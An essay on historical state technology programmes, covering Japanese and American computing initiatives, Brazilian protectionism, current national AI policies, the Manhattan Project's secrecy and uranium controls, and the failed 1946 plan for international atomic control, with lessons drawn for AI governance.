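The Fifth Generation project had a far more ambitious forecast. Its planners thought that the next kind of computer would reason from stored facts and rules, and would need specially designed hardware. For example, given that Ann is Bill's mother and Bill is Carl's father, a logic program with a rule defining grandmothers can work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. A parallel machine can pursue many such inferences at once. The researchers built machines that did this, but ordinary commercial computers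 were improving so quickly that the special hardware lost its advantage, and few people had a use for the software. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The Japanese announcement helped the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) get money from Congress for its Strategic Computing program. DARPA planned three demonstrations: a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help a naval commander manage a battle. The demonstrations relied on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The vehicle could follow a road slowly, but shadows and changes in the light caused it to make errors, and DARPA ended work on it in the late 1980s. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman attribute much of the program's failure to the difficulty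 of combining advances in chips, machines and software into one working system.

But DARPA had funded many university and company teams, some of which were trying other methods. A group at Carnegie Mellon University, partly funded by Strategic Computing, trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a van by imitating a human driver. Neural networks, which learn from examples, later became the basis of modern AI. Hardly anyone running either national programme in 1983 would have predicted this.

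From the late 1970s, Brazil reserved its small-computer market for Brazilian-owned firms, and a 1984 law extended the arrangement for eight years. Local firms did well with banking equipment, which banks badly needed because of high inflation, but their personal computers cost far more than similar machines abroad. In 1995, the economists Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found that these computers had improved quickly in price and performance but had not caught up with the international frontier.

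Catching up was so difficult because foreign producers kept improving. Melitz's model assumes that they have finished learning and that their costs are constant, which is reasonable for cotton yarn in a settled market but badly wrong for computers. Suppose the world price of a computer falls by 20 per cent a year and a protected firm starts at twice that price. Even if the firm cuts its own price by 25 per cent a year, it will need almost eleven years to draw level. A protected firm can therefore learn fast and still fail Mill's half of the test. Until it catches up, the country's banks, schools and factories pay more than the world price for their computers.

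### Why did one of the four succeed?

The VLSI project worked on a component that its members already made and customers already wanted improved. A company that learned to print finer lines could sell the improved component the next year, regardless of what happened to the larger plan. The Fifth Generation project could succeed only if its hardware and programming method both worked as planned and the customers it imagined appeared. If each of these three conditions had an even chance of being met, independent of the others, the whole plan had a one-in-eight chance of success.

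Foreign competition probably helped too. Japanese chipmakers had to sell to American computer companies that could buy elsewhere, and Park expected Korean heavy industry to find export markets, whereas Brazilian computer firms sold mainly to customers who had no alternative. Barwick and colleagues contrast East Asian governments, which withdrew support from firms that performed badly, with Latin American governments, which had no good way to do so. A government needs to know when the firms it supports are doing badly, and export sales are a measure of performance that is difficult to fake.

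Four programmes are too few to prove much, and these differed in size, purpose and country. VLSI had the easiest job, because American firms already sold simpler versions of the product it was aiming for. Research agencies should also expect most ambitious projects to fail. On that view, the Fifth Generation was a fairly cheap experiment, at about 5 billion yen a year, and its managers' main mistake was to stay with one method for ten years despite growing evidence against it. DARPA did better by dropping the vehicle and keeping some of the research behind it.

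### Is it enough to lead in the invention?

Japan's success in memory chips also suggests that winning an industry does not guarantee national power. Japan led in chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. In the 1990s American productivity grew faster, partly because companies in every kind of business had learned to use computers.

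Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, builds a general theory on cases like this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely through its economy. This matters more, in his view, than dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries and collecting the profits, which is how the usual theory explains a country's rise. Spreading a technology takes decades, and it depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a farm, a warehouse or a hospital than on having the best scientists.

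His clearest example is the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had the best research universities and led in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the day. The United States became the world's most productive economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries, from sewing machines to bicycles to cars. Many American engineering schools did little original research but trained many competent mechanical engineers.

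A country with an older version of a technology can gain more from it than the leading country does, if more of its firms use it. If the leader's version makes firms 20 per cent more productive but only one firm in ten uses it, the whole economy gains about 2 per cent. If a rival's older version adds 15 per cent and six firms in ten use it, the rival gains 9 per cent. By this argument, Brazil made a serious mistake when it taxed the use of computers to promote their manufacture, and it would have been a mistake even if Brazil's computer makers had eventually caught up.

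The main objection is that AI may not give followers decades to catch up. If AI systems can do much of the research needed to build better AI systems, a small lead could grow quickly, and the leader might gain a decisive military or economic advantage before the technology spread far. AI might also speed up its own diffusion by doing some of the work that earlier technologies needed many trained engineers to do. Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions in which neither of these things happened, so it can't rule them out, but it does put the burden of proof on people who expect AI to be different. His theory is also about long-run economic power, and a state may have good reasons to fear a rival's weapon even if it never raises productivity.

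Leading in a technology and spreading its use are also less separate than the theory implies. A country can spread only technology it can obtain, and chip controls exist partly to limit how widely a rival can use AI. A government that expects to lose access to foreign suppliers may have to build an expensive domestic industry before it can spread the technology.

### What follows for national AI programmes

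The infant-industry argument does not fit America's leading AI companies. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász said that such arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". She was talking about steel, but the point applies even more strongly to American AI developers. The largest American project so far, Stargate, is also mostly private. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced it at the White House in January 2025, with plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House mostly promised to make such projects easier by loosening regulation and speeding up permits. If companies build too many data centres, or build them too early, private investors will bear most of the loss unless the government rescues them.

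American chip manufacturing has a better claim to protection, because the most advanced factories are in Taiwan. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, the main American-owned manufacturer of advanced processors, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Intel fits the infant-industry argument only loosely, since it led the world for decades before it fell behind. The main reason for the purchase is to insure against losing access to Taiwan's factories. The Mill–Bastable test can still be useful if officials state what they would pay for that insurance and then check whether Intel's factories would provide it. Owning shares may also make it harder for the government to cut off support if the company fails, and governments' willingness to do that seems to have mattered in East Asia.

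China's chipmakers are much closer to a true infant industry. They are well behind, they have a huge home market, and American export controls and Beijing's own purchasing policy protect them from Nvidia. As in Brazil, the frontier they are chasing keeps moving. They probably most need learning to spread between firms, such as chip designers, factories and equipment makers. If every province subsidises its own chip company or data centre, China will again be paying for new entrants, which the shipbuilding results suggest is the kind of support with the worst return.

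For AI as a whole, Beijing's plans look more like Ding's advice. The "AI Plus" policy that China's State Council issued in August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Widespread use is a sensible goal, but measuring it is risky. Barwick and colleagues note that Chinese officials' promotions often depend on meeting targets for output and revenue, which helps to explain why subsidies that were poor value remained popular. A factory manager can meet an adoption target by installing software that nobody uses. Figures for output per worker would take longer to collect but would be more reliable.

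Governments with less money have to choose more carefully. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training advanced models. Their chips will be out of date within a few years, as in the example where the gains last only four years. A gigafactory can pay for itself only if it is busy from the start or leaves behind something that lasts longer, such as power connections, trained staff or companies with customers.

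South Korea has tried to plan from the start how it will withdraw support. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by companies that included LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to develop Korean AI models with public help in getting chips and data. It planned to review them about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained. The competition has an end date and a way to remove losers, which China's shipbuilding subsidies lacked for most of the time they ran. Its weakness is that judges score the models rather than their sales, so a model could win every round and still have no customers if Korean firms find an American or Chinese one better and cheaper.

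## What could be controlled before the first atomic bomb was built?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a much bigger government bet than any of the computing programmes. By the end of the war the United States had spent about $1.8 billion on the bomb, or roughly $30 billion in 2016 money, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Some of the scientists and officials involved tried to keep the technology from other countries. A few wanted governments to agree on how to control it before anyone used it.

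### Why physicists could foresee a bomb

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that a neutron, an uncharged particle from an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus in two. This process, called fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons. If two of those neutrons split other nuclei, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, in a chain reaction. After 80 doublings about 10²⁴ nuclei are splitting, roughly as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb this takes less than a millionth of a second. The reaction dies out if, on average, less than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus.

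According to Ord, only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission became public in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then each thought of it within about a week. Physicists could soon work out how much energy a fission releases. They still had to find out how many neutrons it releases, but a good laboratory could measure that.

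They knew much less about how large a bomb would have to be. In May 1939 a French physicist estimated that it would take 44 tons of uranium, too much for any aircraft to carry. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, would be enough. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* told the British government that such a bomb could equal 1,000 tons of dynamite. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and was about eight times as powerful.

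### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, patented it in 1934 and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. He did not know which reaction would make it work, and his guesses were wrong. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, for her 2015 case study of Szilard. Wellerstein says in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that people who took Szilard for a crank in the mid-1930s may have been right on the evidence they had.

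By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he asked Fermi to keep fission research quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled, as quoted in Byers's *Fermi and Szilard*, that the two rarely disagreed about science but disagreed about nearly everything else. Both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. Ord has noticed the same misunderstanding in AI, where developers consider it "conservative" to assume that progress will be slow, while safety researchers consider it "conservative" to assume that it will be fast.

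In March Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing but were withholding their papers. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a proposal that Szilard's circle cabled to Paris on 31 March. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. They would still send papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

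The French replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot-Curie cabled back that he would publish.

The French had fairly good reasons. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they needed to be first with their discoveries to win money for research on nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. A single refusal can defeat a plan like this. If five laboratories are each 80 per cent likely to stay silent, there is only about a one-in-three chance that all of them will. When anyone can act alone, the person most optimistic about acting decides for everyone, which Ord calls the unilateralist's curse.

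The next French paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's study by MIRI, the AI research institute that published it, credits the French paper with causing several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That probably overstates the paper's influence, since so many physicists had already seen the possibility.

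Szilard had more success in 1940. In May he persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to hold back a paper on how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process without realising its importance for bombs. Several scientists protested, which helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a screening committee. American journals sent him their papers on fission, and his committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited group of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so their authors would not lose credit.

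No government official ran this system. It needed the cooperation of only one country's journals, and it began as Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because the screening gradually became the Manhattan Project's secrecy system. But Ord reports that in 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the journals.

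### Did the graphite secret slow Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they are more likely to cause fission. Graphite, a form of carbon, works well only if it is very pure, because impurities absorb too many neutrons. In early 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon itself absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of their group at Columbia University decided to keep it secret.

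Later that year German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon would not work. So they turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and came mainly from one plant in Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant, and the Germans never got enough heavy water.

Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord agrees that withholding it probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, but he notes that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. They would have been more likely to notice a paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, but they might not have believed it over their own result.

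Germany also had other problems. About half of the nuclear physicists cited in the scientific literature before 1933 had left the country. Those who stayed used an inefficient reactor layout until 1945, and in 1942 they did not press for a full industrial programme. MIRI's summary says that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone, but may have made little difference to what happened. This seems right, because in 1940 Szilard could not have known that Germany would fall so far behind, and withholding the paper did very little harm.

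### Buying up the world's uranium

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium outside their countries' territories. A reactor can turn thorium into another bomb material, uranium-233. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, chaired the Trust. The richest known uranium mine was in the Belgian Congo, and that September Belgium agreed to sell them its ore. Ord reports that by the end of the war the two governments controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore.

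Like the later controls on advanced chips, this was input control, but uranium was hard to control because only rich ore is rare, and a country could use common, poorer ore instead. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium. Even with no waste, getting that much would take 100 tonnes of ore that is half uranium, or 50,000 tonnes of ore that is 0.1 per cent uranium. No mining company would have chosen the poorer ore at 1944 prices, but a government that badly wanted a bomb could order it processed whatever the cost.

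The purchases probably made things harder for the Soviet Union, which had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943. They also gave it a reason to be suspicious. In February 1945 a spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, told Moscow that its allies were cornering the uranium market.

### How long would the monopoly last?

Groves expected the Soviet Union to take about 20 years to build a bomb. He thought it had little good uranium, and he doubted that its industry could do precision work that American companies had found difficult. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw American weapons research, told the secretary of war in September 1944 that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. The basic physics was already public, and the Soviet Union had physicists who understood it. A year later Bush wrote to President Truman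 that the secret was mainly in the details of construction and manufacturing. He also warned that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without keeping them from most American scientists too.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. By one Soviet estimate, its spies had supplied 10,000 typewritten pages, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord cites estimates that this espionage saved one to two years. The head of the Soviet programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium-producing reactor by about another year. The programme later got uranium from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Hiroshima had also proved that a bomb was feasible, so Stalin could spend heavily on building one.

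Even if we add back all the time saved by the spying and by the captured uranium, the Soviet bomb would have taken about seven years. The scientists' forecast was therefore too low for a Soviet Union working alone, but much closer than Groves's.

Predicting that a weapon is possible is easier than predicting how long only one country will have it. Physicists in Chicago and Moscow could each measure how many neutrons fission releases and get the same number. Predicting the length of the American monopoly meant guessing how much uranium lay under Soviet territory, how much Stalin would spend to extract it and which of the Allies' own scientists were spies. Groves knew better than almost anyone how hard the bomb had been to build, and this may have misled him about how long the Soviets would need. The Americans had paid to develop several methods at once because they did not know which would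 work, whereas a later country could start with one that had worked.

### Bohr's appeals and the Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr expected the monopoly to be short and thought governments should plan for its end. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to bring the Soviets into a system of joint control, warning that there would otherwise be an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt but that Churchill rejected the idea outright. Roosevelt's support cannot have been very firm, because in September 1944, at his home in Hyde Park, New York, he and Churchill signed a memorandum that kept the project secret and called for inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

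Looking back, Ord thinks Bohr's plan risked little, because Soviet spies already had the technology. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know this. But even given what they knew, telling Stalin that the project existed would have lost them perhaps a year of surprise, since using the bomb would reveal it to everyone. The benefit is harder to judge, because Stalin might have started a crash programme anyway, and he already knew from his spies that his allies were hiding theirs.

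By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were worried about how the United States would use the bomb against Japan. A committee under the physicist James Franck wrote a report, with help from Szilard and several colleagues, according to the Nuclear Museum. Its main recommendation was to demonstrate the bomb outside combat, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard*. The committee argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust the United States would need to negotiate control of the bomb. It also argued that neither secrecy nor buying up uranium would protect the United States for more than a few years, partly because the Soviet Union was so vast that nobody could be sure it had no large deposits.

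Four senior scientists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, reluctantly concluded that they could not find a demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender. Their question was narrower than the one Franck's committee had raised. A demonstration that failed to end the war might still have improved the chances of an agreement with Moscow, though it would have meant more fighting. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan knew the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

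The scientists had more success with secrecy because they wrote the papers and edited the journals themselves. Bohr and Franck needed political leaders to give up an advantage, but the government did not want scientists' advice on policy. In 1941 Roosevelt had reserved policy questions for a small committee, and Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss them. The idea of joint control returned in the plans of 1946, after the bomb had become public and relations with Moscow had worsened.

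### What Grace and Ord infer for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they disagree about secrecy. Hatz reports that Grace credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success at best, and that Ord is more sceptical about secrecy. Grace and Ord disagree less than this suggests, because they are mostly judging different kinds of secrecy. Grace studied scientists who withheld a few results before any large project existed. Ord also thinks that withholding results worked for graphite and plutonium. His doubts come mainly from the later period, when thousands of people worked on the bomb and a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit them.

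Grace wanted to know whether people can do anything useful about a new technology years before it becomes dangerous. Some critics of AI safety work say such efforts rarely succeed. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), from AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, counts Szilard's patent as a reasonably good example of early action on a novel risk that most scientists dismissed. But the patent achieved almost nothing. Szilard's useful work came in 1939 and 1940, after the discovery of fission had made the danger concrete, though his earlier thinking helped him see at once what fission might mean and whom to warn. For AI, the case gives some support to preparing people to act on a warning sign, and much less to choosing a specific policy fifteen years ahead.

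Szilard also tried to speed up American work, most famously through the 1939 letter to Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. The Bulletin says the letter led to a government committee on uranium and eventually to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that it mattered much, because the committee achieved little and the real push came from British scientists in 1941.

Ord concludes that AI safety research has to go on alongside work on capabilities. Some people have instead proposed building more powerful AI first and working out how to control it just before it reaches human-level general intelligence. Ord replies that even with security like that of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

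The spying record supports the first half of this argument, although Ord concedes that Soviet spies had an unusual advantage in the many Western sympathisers they could recruit. The second half is weaker. The Soviet Union had very detailed information about the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but took almost four more years to test one. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries were delayed because they still had to build reactors and make plutonium. A company that stole an AI training method would likewise need enough chips to train a model, but one that stole a finished model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Ord's warning is therefore strongest for AI companies that intend to finish a powerful model first and then make it safe while keeping it locked up.

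Secrecy can also make a race more dangerous. Hatz reports the view of the researchers Zaidi and Dafoe that secrecy damages debate inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. Ord gives an example from 1943, when American scientists knew so little about the German programme that they feared Germany would poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material. They began theoretical work on such a weapon themselves, but dropped it after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try. By then Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, but the Americans did not know that, and fear of a German bomb was still one of the main reasons they were building their own.

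## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

Bohr wanted the Allies to approach Stalin before they used the bomb, but the detailed American offer came ten months after Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States then needed a proposal for it. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which handed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The others were the physicist Oppenheimer and three industrial executives.

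*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium and every plant that could make bomb material from it. The report took seven weeks of work and is the fullest version of what people in the 1940s called international control.

### Why inspection would not be enough

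The consultants began with the idea most people had, which was to ban atomic bombs, let each country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and send inspectors to check. They gave it up because making fuel and making bomb material share most of the same steps. A government could lawfully run a reactor that produced plutonium, and only its intentions would distinguish this from a weapons programme. Other governments would suspect it of building bombs, which would give them a reason to start secret work of their own.

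Inspection would also be an enormous job. One estimate put 300 inspectors in a single plant that separated uranium-235 by diffusion. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want a career of policing and auditing, and thought it might attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

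The consultants still wanted inspectors. They looked for a way to give them less to inspect.

### What the authority would own

Uranium seemed to offer a point of control. It was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium was useful for bombs only with a good deal of uranium to start with. Geologists believed that rich deposits of either metal occurred only under special conditions, so there were a limited number of places to watch.

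The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that into a weapon. This covered uranium mining and refining, enrichment, large plutonium-producing reactors and research on atomic explosives. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would do all of this work itself. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually operate power stations with fuel leased from the Authority.

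Under a simple ban on bombs, an inspector who found a uranium mine would have to establish where the ore was going. Under the Authority's monopoly, any mine, reactor or enrichment plant that someone else opened would be illegal whatever its owner said it was for, so finding it would be enough to give a "red light". A secret programme would need a chain of such installations. If inspectors had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each of five, all five would go unnoticed about one time in six.

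The Authority's own research would keep its staff at least as well informed as anyone trying to evade them. Its engineers would visit national power stations to give technical advice and would learn more there than a policeman could. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might take their evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let them in.

The plan had a technical weakness. The consultants believed the Authority could "denature" plutonium and uranium-235 by adding something that spoiled them for bombs but not for power stations. They admitted that a country could remove the additive, but expected this to take a large effort. They thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power station might need two or three years to make a few bombs. Critics attacked the idea as soon as the plan was public. One was General Groves, who had signed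 the letter passing the plan to Byrnes. He called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to examine the idea, according to a press release of 9 April (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946).

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call denaturing a speculative fix that later experience has not supported. The flaw was serious because the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from stations in national or private hands. Without denaturing, those stations would have held material that their owners could use in bombs.

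### Why seizing a plant would gain little

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the host country, since any United Nations guard would have been little more than a token. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize those on theirs.

Suppose the Authority runs ten plants, each able to make material for ten bombs a year. If all ten are in the United States, an American government that seizes them can make 100 bombs a year while everyone else can make none. If there are two in each of five countries, a government that seizes its two can make 20 a year, but the other four countries can make 80 between them. The first government to seize its plants gets a head start, and everyone knows about the seizure at once.

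The balance would have required building plants in countries that had none, including the Soviet Union. If the system collapsed, those countries would have been closer to a bomb than before. Countries without plants would have depended on the protection of those that had them. The consultants still thought this was better than the alternative, because they expected the American monopoly to disappear anyway.

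### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946 in a speech known as *The Baruch Plan*, which he opened by offering "a choice between the quick and the dead". He kept the Authority but changed its terms.

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters so that no great power could block the punishment. He shifted mining and refining from the Authority to private industry, which weakened the "red light" because once some private mines are lawful, inspectors again have to find out where the ore goes. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest several motives for his changes. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for other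 people's plan, and he may have wanted to limit American losses if the Soviet Union cheated and to protect private business.

Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, though abolishing it would have achieved little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse and the voting rules would no longer matter. Other countries would have to decide for themselves whether to go to war. But the Soviet government had good reason to value its veto, because the United States and its allies had most of the votes in the United Nations.

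On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. All countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy the ones they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would punish them under its own laws. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would oversee compliance, both under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that the Soviet government didn't expect anyone to accept the offer and made it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

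### Who gives up what first?

Both plans were supposed to end with no country owning atomic bombs. They differed most over the order of the steps.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | International survey of uranium, including Soviet deposits | Ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| Later steps | The Authority takes over dangerous plants in stages | Countries destroy all bombs within three months |
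| American bombs | Given up near the end | Given up near the start |
| If it stops halfway | The Soviet Union has revealed its resources, and the United States still has its bombs | The United States has destroyed its bombs, and may not know what the Soviet Union is building |

The transition problem was that each side could prefer the final arrangement to an arms race and still refuse to start, because it would be worse off if the other stopped partway. The veil of uncertainty could not make agreement easier, because by 1946 both governments could see exactly which side each sequence of steps favoured.

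Baruch insisted on surveying Soviet resources first. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could see the results and then leave, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

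Baruch was not solely responsible for the bias. Barnard and colleagues also wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, and they did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start. They told their American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the country would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which would not have reassured Soviet leaders.

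A survey could have been dangerous for the Soviet Union as well as humiliating. In the late 1940s several American generals favoured using force against it before it could build a bomb. American planners had so little intelligence that they had great difficulty choosing targets there, and a list of Soviet mines and reactors would have helped them.

The American government had its own reasons to fear disarming first, as Gromyko proposed. It was demobilising its army and counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. By disarming, it would have given up less than its leaders thought. In January 1946 one military planning committee assumed that the United States had 196 bombs when it had about seven, and Truman did not know the number. American engineers would also have kept their knowledge of how to build more. Even so, Gromyko was asking the United States to disarm before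 it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

Information was harder to handle than bombs because nobody could take it back once it was shared. The United States would have to disclose some of it just so other governments could discuss the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this disclosure might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years.

The usual remedy for a transition problem is to take smaller steps. If each side has to give up something worth 100, whoever goes first risks losing all of it, but if they alternate in 20 equal steps, either side risks only 5 at a time. This works only for things that can be divided and checked. The United States could have dismantled bombs one by one, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back a survey of its uranium once it had shared it. Each side would also have had to admit inspectors to prove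 that it had completed its previous step.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider this last difficulty fundamental. Monitoring thorough enough to convince one country that it will not be surprised can also expose the other to attack. They find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

In December 1945 Byrnes took a looser plan to Moscow, under which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. He left key passages about stages out of the American proposal there, which upset Truman, and he had to put them back. The consultants who wrote the 1946 plan treated the order of steps as a matter for diplomats. They wrote that it might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. They were right about the finished system, but the order of steps was the question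 that most divided the two governments.

### The vote of December 1946 and the reasons for failure

According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. At the end of December 1946, the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Both the United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

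The best single explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb. Historians believe that he had fully committed himself to building one after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". This recollection is late, and the Soviet side is less well studied than the American one, but it fits the documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. According to the collection's editorial commentary, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

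Baruch's terms made it easy for Stalin to refuse, but better terms would probably not have changed his mind. Baruch's terms also resulted partly from American doubts about international control. Many officials thought the United States needed the bomb as long as war with the Soviet Union was possible, and others hoped to use it to win diplomatic concessions. By mid-1946 the administration had given up any hope it had of an agreement, and it kept negotiating so that the Soviet Union would take the blame. Even if Stalin had accepted international control, the plan might well have failed in Washington.

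Secrecy did more harm to American judgement than to the negotiations. Few officials knew how small the stockpile was, and most shared some version of Groves's belief that a Soviet bomb was many years away. A government that expects a long monopoly has less reason to trade it for safety. The public believed in a single "atomic secret" that the country could keep or give away, though scientists kept explaining that no such secret existed.

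Domestic politics put Baruch in charge and also weakened the plan's natural supporters. In the same months, Congress was deciding whether the military or civilians should run the American atomic programme. Scientists who might have examined the international plan put much of their effort into lobbying for civilian control, and Republicans who backed the military on the domestic bill tended to side with it on international control too. These problems made American policy worse, but they do not explain why Moscow rejected the plan.

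The wider quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union mattered more. They were already arguing about Poland, Romania and Germany, and in early 1946 Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed deadline. News of a Soviet spy ring broke at about the same time. All this made the bomb look more useful to each side and the other side's promises look less reliable.

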